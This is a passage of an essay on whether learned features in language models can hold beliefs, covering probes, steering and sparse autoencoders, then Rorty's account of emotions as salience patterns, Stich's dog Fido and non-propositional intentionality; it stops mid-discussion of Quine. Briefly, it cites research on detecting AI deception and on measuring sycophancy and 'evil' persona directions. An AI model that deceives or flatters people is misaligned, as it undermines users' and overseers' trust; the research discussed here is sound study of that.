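# Non-propositional mental states and the attribution of beliefs to learned features in neural networks

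## Propositions, attitudes and learned features

Philosophers of mind use "belief" for the state of taking something to be so, whether or not the person is thinking about it. Most of them class belief, along with wanting, hoping, fearing and intending, as a *propositional attitude*, a state directed at a *proposition*. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. Researchers who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks have adopted some of this vocabulary. They find a pattern in the numbers that a language model computes, notice that the pattern grows stronger with a certain subject matter, and see the model's output change when they alter it. It is then easy to say that the model believes or wants something to be so.

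Attributing a belief to a learned feature can be wrong in several ways, and telling them apart takes some philosophy and engineering. The network may compute the feature but not use it. The feature may track something other than what its label suggests. Even if it tracks the right thing, it may not be a belief, since people also want and suppose things without believing them. Or the belief may exist but belong to something larger than the feature.

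### Attitude and content

A dinner guest believes that the last bus has left, so she walks home. Her host wants it to have left, because he would like her to stay the night. Another guest doesn't know whether it has left, but supposes that it has while he works out whether he could afford a taxi. All three states have the same *content* (what a state represents or is about), the proposition that the last bus has left, but they differ in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the person, A is the attitude and P is a sentence.

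According to functionalism, a common view, attitudes differ in what causes them and what they cause. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that evidence typically produces a belief, the believer treats its content as settled when she reasons about anything it bears on, and she acts in ways that would satisfy her desires if the content were true. Supposing has a much smaller role. The guest thinking about the taxi may conclude that he will need thirty pounds *if* the bus has left, but supposing that it has left does not make him put on his coat.

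Interpreting a machine's states requires identifying both the proposition and the attitude toward it, as the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so a list of active concepts is not enough to identify the proposition. Knowing the proposition is likewise not enough to identify the attitude. A lending system that represents the members of some group as often refused loans may be recording this as a fact or pursuing it as a goal.

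Belief and desire also differ in what should change when they do not match the world. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If list and basket do not match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket (Thompson, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, 1998). Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. A belief should match the world and is true or false, while a desire should bring the world to match it and is satisfied or unsatisfied (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Attitudes*). If the last bus is still at the stop, the guest who believes it has left is mistaken, while her host, who wants it to have left, is only disappointed.

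Philosophers disagree about how well direction of fit distinguishes belief from desire. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell Anscombe's story while opposing accounts that base the distinction on direction of fit. Even as a rough guide, though, the idea suggests something to look for in a network. When the text contradicts an internal state, the state may change, which looks more like belief, or the model's output may work to change the situation, which looks more like desire.

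Philosophers call an attitude *occurrent* when it is active at the moment and *dispositional* when a person holds it without its needing to be active, as with beliefs during sleep. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought. He always holds the belief dispositionally, and he holds it occurrently when someone walks in wearing one. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where occurrent attitudes would lie in the numbers a network computes for a particular input, and dispositional ones in its weights, the numbers that are set by training and stay the same across inputs.

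### From text to activations

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. Text enters as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the model maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers. This initial vector does not depend on context, so "it" starts with the same numbers in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on which tokens matter in the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. One of these tokens is added to the text, and the process repeats.

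A network's *activation* at a layer is the numbers it computes there for one input. Training adjusts the weights over a vast quantity of text until the network predicts well, and no engineer assigns a meaning to any particular number. Chalmers estimates that the activation for a single token in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, contains over 10,000 numbers, though the exact figure is proprietary.

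### Directions, probes and steering

Three numbers are enough to show what researchers do with such a list. Let the activation for one token be

a = (3, 7, 4).

A *direction* is a fixed weighting of the numbers in a layer. Let one direction be d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and imagine that texts about buses tend to produce activations that lie far along it. To find how far a lies along d, multiply the numbers in pairs and add the results:

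a · d = (3 × 0.6) + (7 × 0.8) + (4 × 0) = 1.8 + 5.6 + 0 = 7.4.

This is the *projection* of a on d. The projection changes from sentence to sentence while the direction stays fixed, so a network can have a direction for buses even when nothing about buses is active.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect some fact from a network's activations, often with this kind of sum. A researcher gathers activations from sentences about buses and from sentences about other things, and a training procedure finds the weighting and threshold that best separate them. With a threshold of 5, the probe would class the activation above as one about buses. Researchers can also find a direction without a classifier, by taking the average activation over one set of texts and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. *SLAM* (2026) builds its directions on this principle. Labels can also name traits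 of the persona a model displays. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), researchers have measured such traits by projecting activations onto directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

*Steering* means adding or subtracting a direction while the network runs. Adding five times d, which is (3, 4, 0), gives

a + 5d = (6, 11, 4), and (a + 5d) · d = 3.6 + 8.8 = 12.4.

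The reading has gone up by exactly 5, and the later layers use the altered numbers. If the model now mentions buses where it otherwise would not have, the direction has some influence on what it writes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents this as the point of steering, which can show whether changing a pattern changes a behaviour, whereas a probe can show that the two occur together.

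Researchers call a direction such as d a *feature*, but they use the word in two ways. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages, sometimes from the same paper, in which a feature is either a piece of the network or something in the world that the network detects, such as a dog's snout. The essay recommends the philosophers' distinction between a *vehicle*, which does the representing, and the content it carries. The first sense of "feature" is the useful one for asking about beliefs. In that sense, a feature is a direction or other internal variable, found by training, that researchers treat as standing for something, and the label they give it does not establish what it stands for.

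### Overlapping directions

Much of this work rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. Early support came from arithmetic on word vectors. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the standard example, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not all.

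One complication follows from counting. A model seems to need far more features than it has numbers in a layer. The usual explanation, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets out under the name of superposition, is that networks store features as overlapping directions. The toy example shows what overlap does. Let e = (0, 0.6, 0.8) be a direction for weather. Then

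5d + 5e = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (3, 7, 4) = a.

The activation combined the bus direction d and the weather direction e in equal parts. Its reading along d was 7.4, but only 5 of that came from d. The other 2.4 came from e, which points partly in the same direction. For the same reason, adding 5d to steer the bus feature also raises the reading along e from 7.4 to 9.8, even if the change to the weather feature is unintended.

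A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) gives the form of the sum:

a = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α_W w_W + b.

Each w is a direction, each α is the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a fixed offset. The list of W directions is much longer than the activation, but nearly all the strengths are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation accurately and penalises it for using many directions at once. On the toy activation, an ideal autoencoder would return a strength of 5 for d, 5 for e and nothing else. The autoencoder needs no labelled examples, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for.

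Chalmers describes the best-known application, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Its largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified the matching direction, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, but Claude itself had supplied the interpretations. Other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate unit, and the title of the coffee-and-coffins paper refers to an odder mismatch between a unit's label and what activates it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* cites evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear baselines.

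### What could show that a feature has the wrong label

Millière and Buckner consider the hypothesis that an activation pattern represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. For this to be true, the pattern must carry that information and the model must use it. Researchers test the first condition with a probe on sentences it has not seen before. They test the second by erasing the information, while changing the rest of the activation as little as possible, and checking whether verbs stop agreeing with their subjects.

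These two results are not enough, on their account, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. If bees as well as flies set off a cell in a frog's brain, one could say that the cell stands for "fly or bee" and never errs. To say that it stands for flies and sometimes misfires, one needs an account of what the cell is for, which philosophers usually derive from its history of selection. For a network, that history is its training. Given such an account, errors become informative. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" from the activation. If the researcher can correct the verb by shifting the activation towards "singular", that is evidence, though not proof, that the mistake came from a false representation inside the model.

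Passing all of these tests would justify attributing content to a feature, but would not by itself justify attributing an attitude, such as belief, toward that content. The same decoding and intervention results could occur for something the network treats as settled, something it represents only to continue a story, or an outcome that its outputs tend to bring about.

### What it is that believes

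"The model believes" can attribute a belief to at least three things, which need not agree: a character the network writes, the network itself, or a feature inside it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter from a sailor in 1400 who is certain that the sun circles the earth. The sailor believes this, but the network will say the opposite if someone asks it a plain question about astronomy. A feature inside the network may activate strongly for sentences that are true, or perhaps for sentences that the surrounding text treats as true. The letter distinguishes these two possibilities because it treats a false sentence as true.

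The familiar helpful assistant is a character, though this is easy to overlook. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters in their first stage of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a user who asks a chatbot for its opinion gets the Assistant's opinion. In a summary of the work, Anthropic says it is confident that this is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete explanation.

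Studies of the whole network locate beliefs differently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity behind a model's answers to many different prompts, so that no single answer is the belief, and asks whether attributing it helps an observer predict what the model will do in new circumstances. Role-play complicates this approach too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. An experimenter who rewrites the prompt may therefore change the model's belief or only prompt it to play a part, and the output can look the same in both cases.

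Philosophers disagree about what can hold the beliefs attributed to learned features and about what the content of those beliefs is. Chalmers defends the search for attitudes inside networks, in a broadened sense of "attitude" that does not require a mind. Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett tie belief to patterns in the behaviour of a whole system, which leaves little reason to credit any one part with a belief. Sceptics about content doubt that one "that"-clause captures what a feature represents better than its rivals do. Some features may shift the emphasis of whatever the network is doing, without recording facts or setting goals. Human psychology may already contain similar *non-propositional* states, which guide perception or action and whose content, if any, is not a proposition. Emotions are one candidate. Some philosophers, including Ronald de Sousa, have described emotions as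 patterns of salience, which are structured tendencies to notice and connect some things and to overlook others.

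## Rorty's account of emotions as patterns of salience

An influential argument for non-propositional mental states comes from Amélie Oksenberg Rorty, who taught philosophy at Rutgers University from 1961 to 1988, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2008). She is a different philosopher from Richard Rorty, the American pragmatist. In *Explaining Emotions* (1978), she describes a husband who believes that his wife has died in a plane crash. His grief ends when he learns that she missed the plane. But people often stay angry after accepting that nobody wronged them, or stay afraid of things they know to be harmless. Rorty calls this "akrasia of the emotions", extending a Greek term for acting against one's own better judgement.

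Rorty starts from stubborn emotions because she expects them to reveal causes that also operate in ordinary emotions but are hard to notice when emotion and belief agree. A theory built on the husband's case would need little more than his belief about the crash and his love for his wife, and stubborn emotions would seem like exceptions to it. *Bringing the Passions Back In* (Kingston and Ferry, 2008) reprints her paper with slight revisions and a postscript, in which she adds that employers, advertising and the wider economy also train people's emotional habits.

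### A resentful employee

Jonah, a news writer, resents his editor, Esther, whom he finds domineering. Esther consults her staff with unusual care and often follows their consensus against her own judgement. When Jonah's colleagues point this out, he gives up the idea that she is a dictator, but now says that she secretly enjoys the demands the job forces her to make. He sees a smirk where his colleagues see a smile. In time he accepts that she is no tyrant, but her assignments still give him a dull, resentful ache. When a new editor, Anita, arrives, he is seething before she has put her family photographs on her desk. Yet he finds many of the secretaries charming and patronises them, though they are tougher than either editor.

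To explain Jonah's resentment, Rorty separates the event that triggers an emotion from the history that gives the event its power. Jonah feels resentful when Esther hands him an assignment, but nothing in the assignment accounts for so strong a reaction. Rorty calls the history behind it the *significant cause*, which may go back many years and which Jonah may have forgotten. She also distinguishes Esther herself, the *target* of the resentment, from Esther as Jonah sees her. His resentment depends on a description of her as domineering, which can be false.

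Jonah's history has its effect by leaving him with what Rorty calls a *magnetising disposition*, a tendency to seek out and create the conditions that trigger other tendencies. In her example, an irascible man loses his temper easily, but he also looks for frustration and provocation, because he sees situations as frustrating.

Jonah's disposition could sustain itself as follows. He watches Esther for signs of command, so her tone when she hands out work strikes him, but the meeting at which she gave way to her staff does not. What strikes him supports his view of her as domineering. That view strengthens his resentment, which keeps him watching. The disposition therefore explains his feelings and actions indirectly, through the perceptions, beliefs and desires it makes likely. When his colleagues correct one of those beliefs, the habit that produced it remains.

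Rorty then adds that Jonah has nightmares in which his mother is trying to kill him, refuses to wear scarves even in the coldest weather, and sweats when he walks through the scarf section at Woolworth's. When he was a child, his mother was affectionate but awkward. She knitted him scarves from itchy wool and tied them tightly round his throat with a quick, harsh movement. She never came close to killing him, but she was sometimes exasperated and angry, and he sensed it. Rorty counts the tight scarf and the pain Jonah felt as one cause, because a description of the knot alone would not explain its effect on him.

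But his brother Abednego wore the same kind of scarf, and if he grew up without Jonah's troubles, the scarves alone cannot explain them. When Abednego was born, their father was away in the army and Jonah went to stay with a grandfather he adored. The grandfather loathed Jonah's mother, whom he thought domineering and blamed for ruining his son, and he unintentionally conveyed this to Jonah. Jonah, already afraid of losing his mother's affection, adopted his grandfather's way of seeing her, and what might have been a passing mood became a habit.

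At this point Jonah has done something reasonable, since children generally benefit from absorbing the attitudes of the adults they depend on. Philosophers who study interpretation often appeal to a *principle of charity*, under which an interpreter assumes that people's beliefs are mostly true or sensible. An interpreter who applied this principle to Jonah's resentment today would look for a present belief that justifies it. Rorty applies it instead to the childhood in which he acquired the habit, so she can make sense of him without attributing to him any belief that would make his resentment reasonable now.

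Rorty invented Jonah and wrote his childhood to fit his symptoms. The story shows that an explanation of this kind is coherent, but psychologists would have to find out how many real resentments have such a history. Rorty accepts that some stubborn emotions have none. In *War and Peace*, Tolstoy's elderly Countess Rostov needs to be angry, merry and peevish every few days, and her family tries to arrange suitable occasions. Rorty says that when someone has a hormonal imbalance, the state of their glands may be enough to explain the emotion.

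### The hidden-belief explanation

A simpler explanation is that Jonah still believes something bad about Esther and does not admit it. This fits well with *cognitivism*, the family of theories that explain emotions through beliefs or judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* names Robert Solomon, Jerome Neu and Martha Nussbaum as philosophers who identify emotions with judgements. On their view, my anger at someone is the judgement that he has wronged me, so a person whose anger outlasts his change of mind has made two conflicting judgements and fully given up neither.

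Ordinary cases support cognitivism. Kingston and Ferry take an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a man is proud of having read three books last week. A friend shows him that he read only one. If he agrees but says he is still proud of having read three, nobody will understand him. Pride in an achievement seems to require believing in the achievement, as envy seems to require believing that someone else has something good.

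Rorty agrees that some emotions work like this, and that people sometimes deceive themselves about what they believe, but she has doubts about attempts to say what Jonah's hidden belief is. If he thought that people in authority tend to be authoritarian, he should also resent Abe Zloty, the editor-in-chief, who is far more peremptory than Esther, but he does not. The belief that women become insufferable when they have authority fits his behaviour better, but Jonah is sceptical and rarely generalises, let alone so wildly. Even if he did believe it, the belief would only partly explain his resentment, because someone would still have to say why he believes it and why the evidence does not change his mind.

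Rorty also questions the evidence that the person has kept the old belief. Often the only sign of it is the emotion that the belief is supposed to explain. He denies having the belief, and apart from the emotional episode he behaves like someone who does not have it. To maintain that he still has it, the cognitivist must add that he is deceiving himself on a large scale. Rorty says that self-deception has its own signs, such as frozen features and systematic failures in action. Without them, she thinks, the emotion alone is poor grounds for diagnosing it.

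Jonah is an awkward example for this second argument because his feelings also show in how he treats people. He is hostile to a new editor he hardly knows but indulgent towards tougher women in junior posts. One would expect this from a man with a low opinion of women in power, and a man who dislikes generalisations may still hold one he would be ashamed to state. Rorty's argument is stronger against hidden beliefs in general than against this one.

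A further difficulty for the cognitivist is that an emotion that outlasts a change of judgment does not look much like a self-contradiction. Aaron Ben-Ze'ev, in Solomon's collection *Thinking about Feeling* (2004), distinguishes slow, conscious deliberation from fast, largely automatic processing, which relies on ready-made patterns from evolution and personal history. Fear can continue after a person has concluded that the danger is over, because some automatic evaluations are so fixed that deliberation cannot change them. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists when the viewer knows better. A stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, but she does not believe that it is both bent and straight. If fear resembles the illusion, a person who is still afraid need not believe both that she is in danger and that she is safe.

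Ben-Ze'ev still calls the automatic response an evaluation, and a cognitivist could count it as a special kind of judgement. Rorty considers this move too. If "belief" covers whatever gives an emotion its direction, some beliefs will respond to evidence in the usual way and others will not, and explaining the difference will require the same history of attention and interpretation as before. The cognitivist would still have to explain why some of these beliefs persist, just as they had to explain why some emotions do.

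### How far Rorty denies propositional content

Philosophers call a mental state *intentional* when it is directed at something or about something, whether or not anyone intends anything by it. Rorty thinks that Jonah's habits of attention are intentional in this sense, but that they need not be beliefs. She suggests a gradual scale from belief to physical sensitivity:

1. Beliefs that a person could state as propositions, with clear conditions under which they would be true.
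2. Vague beliefs, such as the belief that good friends are better than riches, whose truth conditions one can give only roughly.
3. Salience patterns that one could restate as general beliefs. A habit of noticing what seems domineering in women's behaviour, and missing what seems competent or insecure, might in principle amount to a set of predictions about how women will behave.
4. Salience patterns that resist such restatement, such as a habit of noticing how easily an army could defend a landscape, and not whether it is fertile or beautiful.
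5. Patterns that a purely physical description could in principle capture in full, such as the tendency of pain to claim more attention than pleasure.

On Rorty's scale, Jonah's habit is one of the patterns that one could turn into beliefs, so a way of looking at a landscape is a better example of a state without a proposition. A retired officer on a walking holiday may notice the ridge above the road and the cover behind the farmhouse without predicting that anything good will come of thinking about defence, and he may prefer meadows to ridges. Rorty similarly distinguishes a painter's habit of attending to the colours in a landscape more than to its lines from a preference for colour in paintings.

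The officer's companion, a farmer, could agree that the ridge commands the road and that the farmhouse has no cover to the north, yet seldom think of either. The two men could share all such beliefs and still differ in which truths come to mind first and which questions they go on to ask. A critic might describe the officer's habit as a large bundle of propositions, but the bundle would capture this difference only if it included one about what matters most, and the officer may not believe that defence matters most on a walking holiday.

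Rorty therefore denies only that the directedness of an emotion always consists in a belief. She does not deny that emotions often contain beliefs or that salience patterns produce them. Jonah's habit led him to believe first that Esther was a dictator and then that she enjoyed giving orders. Rorty describes her reasons for the scale as good but inconclusive. She also leaves open whether the earliest causes of a habit are intentional. A feverish child who finds loud noises painful may be frightened by thunder before she takes it for a sign of danger. Because of that early fright, she may later fear it as something dangerous.

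Rorty did not propose that all emotions are salience patterns. She wrote in her 1978 paper that emotions do not form a natural class, and she defended this at length in a 2004 essay, "Enough Already with 'Theories of the Emotions'". Carty (2024), in *Should We Bother With “Theories of the Emotions”?*, reconstructs her argument. It includes a short dialogue with someone who says that emotions are evaluative judgements. When asked whether an estimate of the stock market is therefore an emotion, he restricts the theory to judgements that are erroneous or incomplete. In response to further counterexamples, he requires that the judgements motivate action, and then that certain feelings accompany them, so motives and feelings return to a theory that had given judgement the central place.

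Rorty also objects that theorists sort emotions using distinctions that do not fit them, such as active and passive, or voluntary and involuntary. One bout of anger may overwhelm a person, while another comes from policies that he chose and could have given up. Carty notes that Robert C. Roberts has challenged Rorty's conclusion, and that emotions might have something essential in common even if they are not a natural kind. But if Rorty is right, salience can explain why some emotions persist without being what makes a state an emotion.

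### Relevance and trust

Ronald de Sousa gave salience a larger role. In his article *The rationality of emotions* (1979), he credits Rorty's paper and his conversations with her. He begins by complaining that decision theorists have worked out how to assess the rationality of desires and actions, but have left emotions no role except disrupting the process. In his book *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), he argues that emotions help solve a problem that reasoning cannot solve alone. A person deciding what to do knows a vast number of things, almost all of them irrelevant. She cannot check each one for relevance, since that is the work she needs to avoid. She can use logic to work out what follows from her beliefs, but not to decide which of the endless consequences are worth drawing.

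On de Sousa's account, an emotion temporarily narrows which evidence a person considers, which inferences she draws and which options seem open to her. His example is Iago, who makes Othello jealous largely by directing his attention and suggesting questions for him to ask. Once Othello is jealous, he treats ordinary events as clues that his wife is unfaithful. The account also suggests that argument so often fails against an emotion because the person hearing it is already attending to whatever supports the other side.

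A note in the 1979 article describes two ways a psychoanalyst might draw conclusions about a patient. She might classify the case, for instance as an oedipal problem, and infer what the textbook says follows. Or she might let herself feel an emotion that fits the patient's situation and follow the inferences it suggests. De Sousa thinks good analysts aim for the second, despite its risks. The example distinguishes having a belief about a situation from having an emotion that guides inquiry into it. Training and the task at hand can also settle what is relevant, so the example does not show that only emotions do. A proofreader, for instance, can notice a missing comma in a letter that leaves her calm.

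Karen Jones uses the idea to explain trust. *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996) treats emotions as partly made up of patterns of salience and tendencies of interpretation, which give rise to beliefs but are not themselves beliefs. Her later essay *The Politics of Intellectual Self-Trust* (2012) is about people's confidence in their own minds. A graduate student with excellent results might sincerely believe that she is competent, yet notice every frown in a seminar, hear a request for clarification as an accusation, and keep checking her work long after finding it correct. On a salience account, her self-distrust lies in how she notices and interprets things, so her belief in her competence can still be genuine.

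Nancy Daukas has challenged Jones by suggesting that deep-seated beliefs sustain such self-distrust. Her suggestion is harder to dismiss than the corresponding claim about Jonah. The belief is easy to state, since the student may think at some level that she is not good enough. It could also show in decisions she makes calmly, such as choosing a safer topic or not applying for a prize. If self-distrust guides her plans as well as her attention, Rorty's objection that the emotion is the only evidence for the belief does not apply. Jones's explanation may fit some cases of self-distrust and Daukas's may fit others, and we cannot tell from the student's sincere report which fits hers.

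### Whether salience can be irrational

A belief can go wrong by being false or unsupported, but it is less clear how a salience pattern could go wrong. Everything Jonah notices about Esther might be true, including her sharp voice on a busy afternoon. Sebastian Watzl, in *Structuring Mind* (2017), describes attention as a structure of priorities, so two people might perceive and believe the same things but rank them differently. In a later essay on the ethics of attention, he argues that philosophers should ask which norms apply to attention. If such norms exist, Jonah could be at fault for his ranking even if all his observations are accurate.

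Rorty prefers to call some emotions inappropriate or harmful rather than irrational, and she assesses them at several levels. Fearing a lion in a zoo may be unreasonable, but it is good that people become frightened before they have time to reason, and that the fear does not vanish as soon as they do. Jonah's habit harms him and Esther, but the capacity through which he acquired it helps most children.

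Moonyoung Song has proposed a more demanding standard, on which emotions have the function of tracking what is objectively salient. In *Attending with Feeling* (2026), Juliette Vazard discusses this proposal using the case of a bereaved person whose grief continues while living people need attention. On Song's view, even if the grief fits the loss and is fully justified, it is epistemically deficient because it draws attention away from what matters most. Vazard replies that Song misidentifies the failure. It may be practical or moral, and often the problem is that the person lacks another emotion the situation calls for, such as concern for the people around him.

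This dispute bears on whether emotions have propositional content. If an emotion tracks what is salient, it can be accurate or inaccurate, and a cognitivist can state the condition for its accuracy as a proposition, namely that the loss matters more than anything else here and now. Song's standard therefore makes it easier to say that the emotion contains a judgement. Vazard's reply removes one reason for thinking so, since a person can lack an emotion without having made a false judgement.

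Vazard accepts that emotions organise attention. Other philosophers have suggested that a mourner whose grief ought to have faded is at fault for continuing to think about the dead. She replies that a thought does not hold a person's attention merely by occurring, whereas grief presents the loss as calling for attention. She proposes that people are responsible for cultivating their *sensibilities*, the long-standing concerns that determine which features of a situation affect them. Sensibilities have a history and shape later responses, much as magnetising dispositions do in Rorty's account.

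Monteleone (2013) holds a similar view in *Feeling in Character*, which opens with a shopkeeper who hates some customers because of their race. On this account, he can be criticized for the hatred because his habits of attention reveal what he deeply cares about, not because of the hatred's propositional content. Monteleone thinks the attention in an emotion is voluntary, but Rorty is more doubtful that people choose their emotions, because emotional habits are so hard to change.

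### What a salience account predicts

The two explanations of Jonah suggest different ways for him to change. If a hidden belief about women in authority keeps his resentment going, bringing it into the open and refuting it should help. Rorty thinks he will make little progress by learning not to resent Esther, then Anita, then the next woman in charge. He needs to recognise these resentments as one kind with one history, so that he can be alert to the situations that trigger them. He might still need to do this after accepting every fact about Esther.

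They also predict different behavior from Jonah when he is not facing Esther. If he secretly believes that she is domineering, he should expect her to overrule the staff next week, bet accordingly and warn a friend against working for her. On a salience account, he could advise his friend to take the job and correctly predict that Esther will consult everyone. He could then watch a recording of the meeting and remember each of her sharp remarks but none of her concessions. The distortion would appear in what he notices and remembers, and in how he interprets an ambiguous smile.

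The two accounts also differ on what happens after a successful correction. If a belief sustains Jonah's resentment, the resentment should fade once he gives up the belief. If a salience pattern sustains it, he is likely to find a new complaint on the same theme, as he did when he stopped calling Esther a dictator and began to suspect her of enjoying her power. A change in attention might also help him when no new fact would. Suppose he spends a week counting how often she asks for other people's opinions. He already knew that she consulted her staff, so the count may teach him little, but it would make him practise noticing something else. If his resentment eased, a salience account could readily explain why, whereas a cognitivist would have to say that the exercise gave new force to evidence he already had.

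No single result would settle the matter, because a salience pattern can produce a belief that then persists independently of it. Jonah may have begun by giving one thing too much attention and ended with a settled opinion about women in authority, in which case he would need to correct both the pattern and the opinion. A cognitivist could also explain accurate bets by saying that the hidden belief does not affect them. But a state that does not affect what Jonah predicts, bets on or advises lacks much of what functionalists count as belief, and the cognitivist would still need to explain why it influences what he notices.

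## Other states that guide action without a settled proposition

Philosophers have offered several states as exceptions to the propositional model, including the retired officer's eye for defensible ground. Love and fear may be about a person rather than a fact. Maps and perceptions can be accurate or inaccurate without being structured like sentences. Some animal signals both report a situation and prompt a response, and some skilled responses may have no content at all.

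The claim that such a state has no proposition as its content is easy to confuse with the claim that it lacks determinate content, meaning that no single "that"-clause captures it better than its rivals. Stephen Stich's example of a dog and its bone helps to distinguish the two claims.

### A dog and its bone

Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich, 1979) begins with the obvious explanation that Fido believes there is a bone there and wants it. We explain a man's trip to the refrigerator for a beer in the same way. Dogs and people are similar enough in ancestry and behaviour that it would be surprising if such explanations worked only for people.

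But Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and he could not tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein. We would not say that a person this ignorant had beliefs about bones. The words "meat", "yard" and "bury" raise the same difficulty, as will almost any others we try.

David Armstrong suggested that our reports of animal beliefs are loose. On his view, a dog has some concept that picks out roughly the things we call bones, and psychologists may one day discover what that concept is. Stich replies that English has no way of reporting beliefs this loosely. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman will audit his class, and suppose that the people who will audit it happen to be exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It does not follow that Jones believes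 the chairman has seen such a birth.

Armstrong could answer Stich's first objection by inventing a looser verb, so Stich adds a second. Psychologists might one day list all the properties of shape, surface and chemistry that together trigger Fido's response to bones. Saying that Fido believes an object with those properties is in front of him would be even less plausible than the original report, since only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that.

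Stich concludes that people can say what a creature believes only if its other beliefs largely match their own, but he doesn't infer from this that the dog Fido has no beliefs. A scientist in the distant future who explained a theory unlike any we know would surely be expressing beliefs, even though we could not say what they were. Fido may likewise have states that interact with perception and desire as beliefs do, but whose content we cannot specify. Stich thinks the ordinary concept of belief leaves open whether to count these states as beliefs, and he borrows his young son's verdict that animals "a little bit" do have beliefs and "a little bit" don't.

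Stich may be asking too much of a belief report. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen give the example of Davy, who comes home crying from his first day at school. His mother says he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy does not know the teacher is Mexican, yet the report explains why he is crying. No two people have exactly the same background beliefs, so reports about people are approximate too.

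Stich says that a belief without specifiable content has no obvious conditions under which it would be true. But if Fido digs and finds nothing, he seems to have been wrong about something. If so, his state can be true or false, and the difficulty is choosing a sentence that expresses it.

This is easier to understand on the theory that a proposition is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, rather than something built like a sentence. Papineau similarly holds in *Teleosemantics* that every representation, including a map or a picture, divides the possibilities into those that make it true and those that do not. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) considers how Robert Stalnaker's version of the theory could describe the thoughts of animals without language.

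Suppose either a bone or a rubber copy is buried, either by the fence or under the tree, which makes four possibilities. Fido has watched his master dig by the fence. The content of his state is the pair of possibilities it fits, a bone or a copy by the fence, and it excludes the other two. The report "There is a bone by the fence" is too narrow because it leaves out the copy. "There is a bone or a copy by the fence" picks out the right set but relies on a distinction Fido cannot draw. On this theory, this does not matter because the sentence is only our way of identifying the set.

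This is a strong reply to Stich, but it has two problems. Every truth of arithmetic holds in all possible worlds, so on this theory they are all the same proposition, and anyone who believed that 2 + 2 = 4 would believe the rest. The theory also doesn't guarantee that Fido's belief has a determinate content. If nothing about him settles whether he would dig for a copy with the right shape but no smell, then a set of possible worlds that includes that possibility and a set that excludes it describe him equally well.

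The truth of a thought can also depend on something the thinker does not represent. If someone in London wakes to the sound of rain and thinks that it is raining, her thought is true only if it is raining in London, even though she is not thinking about London. *Situatedness and intentionality*, which builds on John Perry's analysis of such thoughts, proposes that what is salient in a situation determines which unrepresented features a thought's truth can depend on. If so, a salience pattern could help determine which proposition someone is thinking without itself having propositional content.

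### Fearing Superman

*Limits of Propositionalism* gives the example of Lex Luthor, who stays away from the Fortress of Solitude because he suspects that Superman is there and he fears Superman. The suspicion has a proposition as its content, but the fear seems to be directed only at Superman. If Superman has gone out, the suspicion is false, but it is much harder to say what would make the fear false. We had several sentences to choose from with Fido, but Luthor's fear does not seem to need one.

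In *Non-Propositional Intentionality*, Grzankowski and Montague use "propositionalism" for the view that every mental state directed at something is fundamentally directed at a proposition. They complain that philosophers often assume this view without argument. Franz Brentano, whose 1874 work drew philosophers' attention to the directedness of mental states, held the opposite view that even beliefs are directed at things. For him, to believe that there are ghosts is simply to believe in ghosts.

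Propositionalists can try to paraphrase the apparent exceptions. W. V. Quine suggested in 1956 that "Mary wants a sloop" is best understood as "Mary wants that she have a sloop", because the shorter sentence has two meanings. Mary may want one particular boat:

∃x (x is a sloop and Mary wants x).

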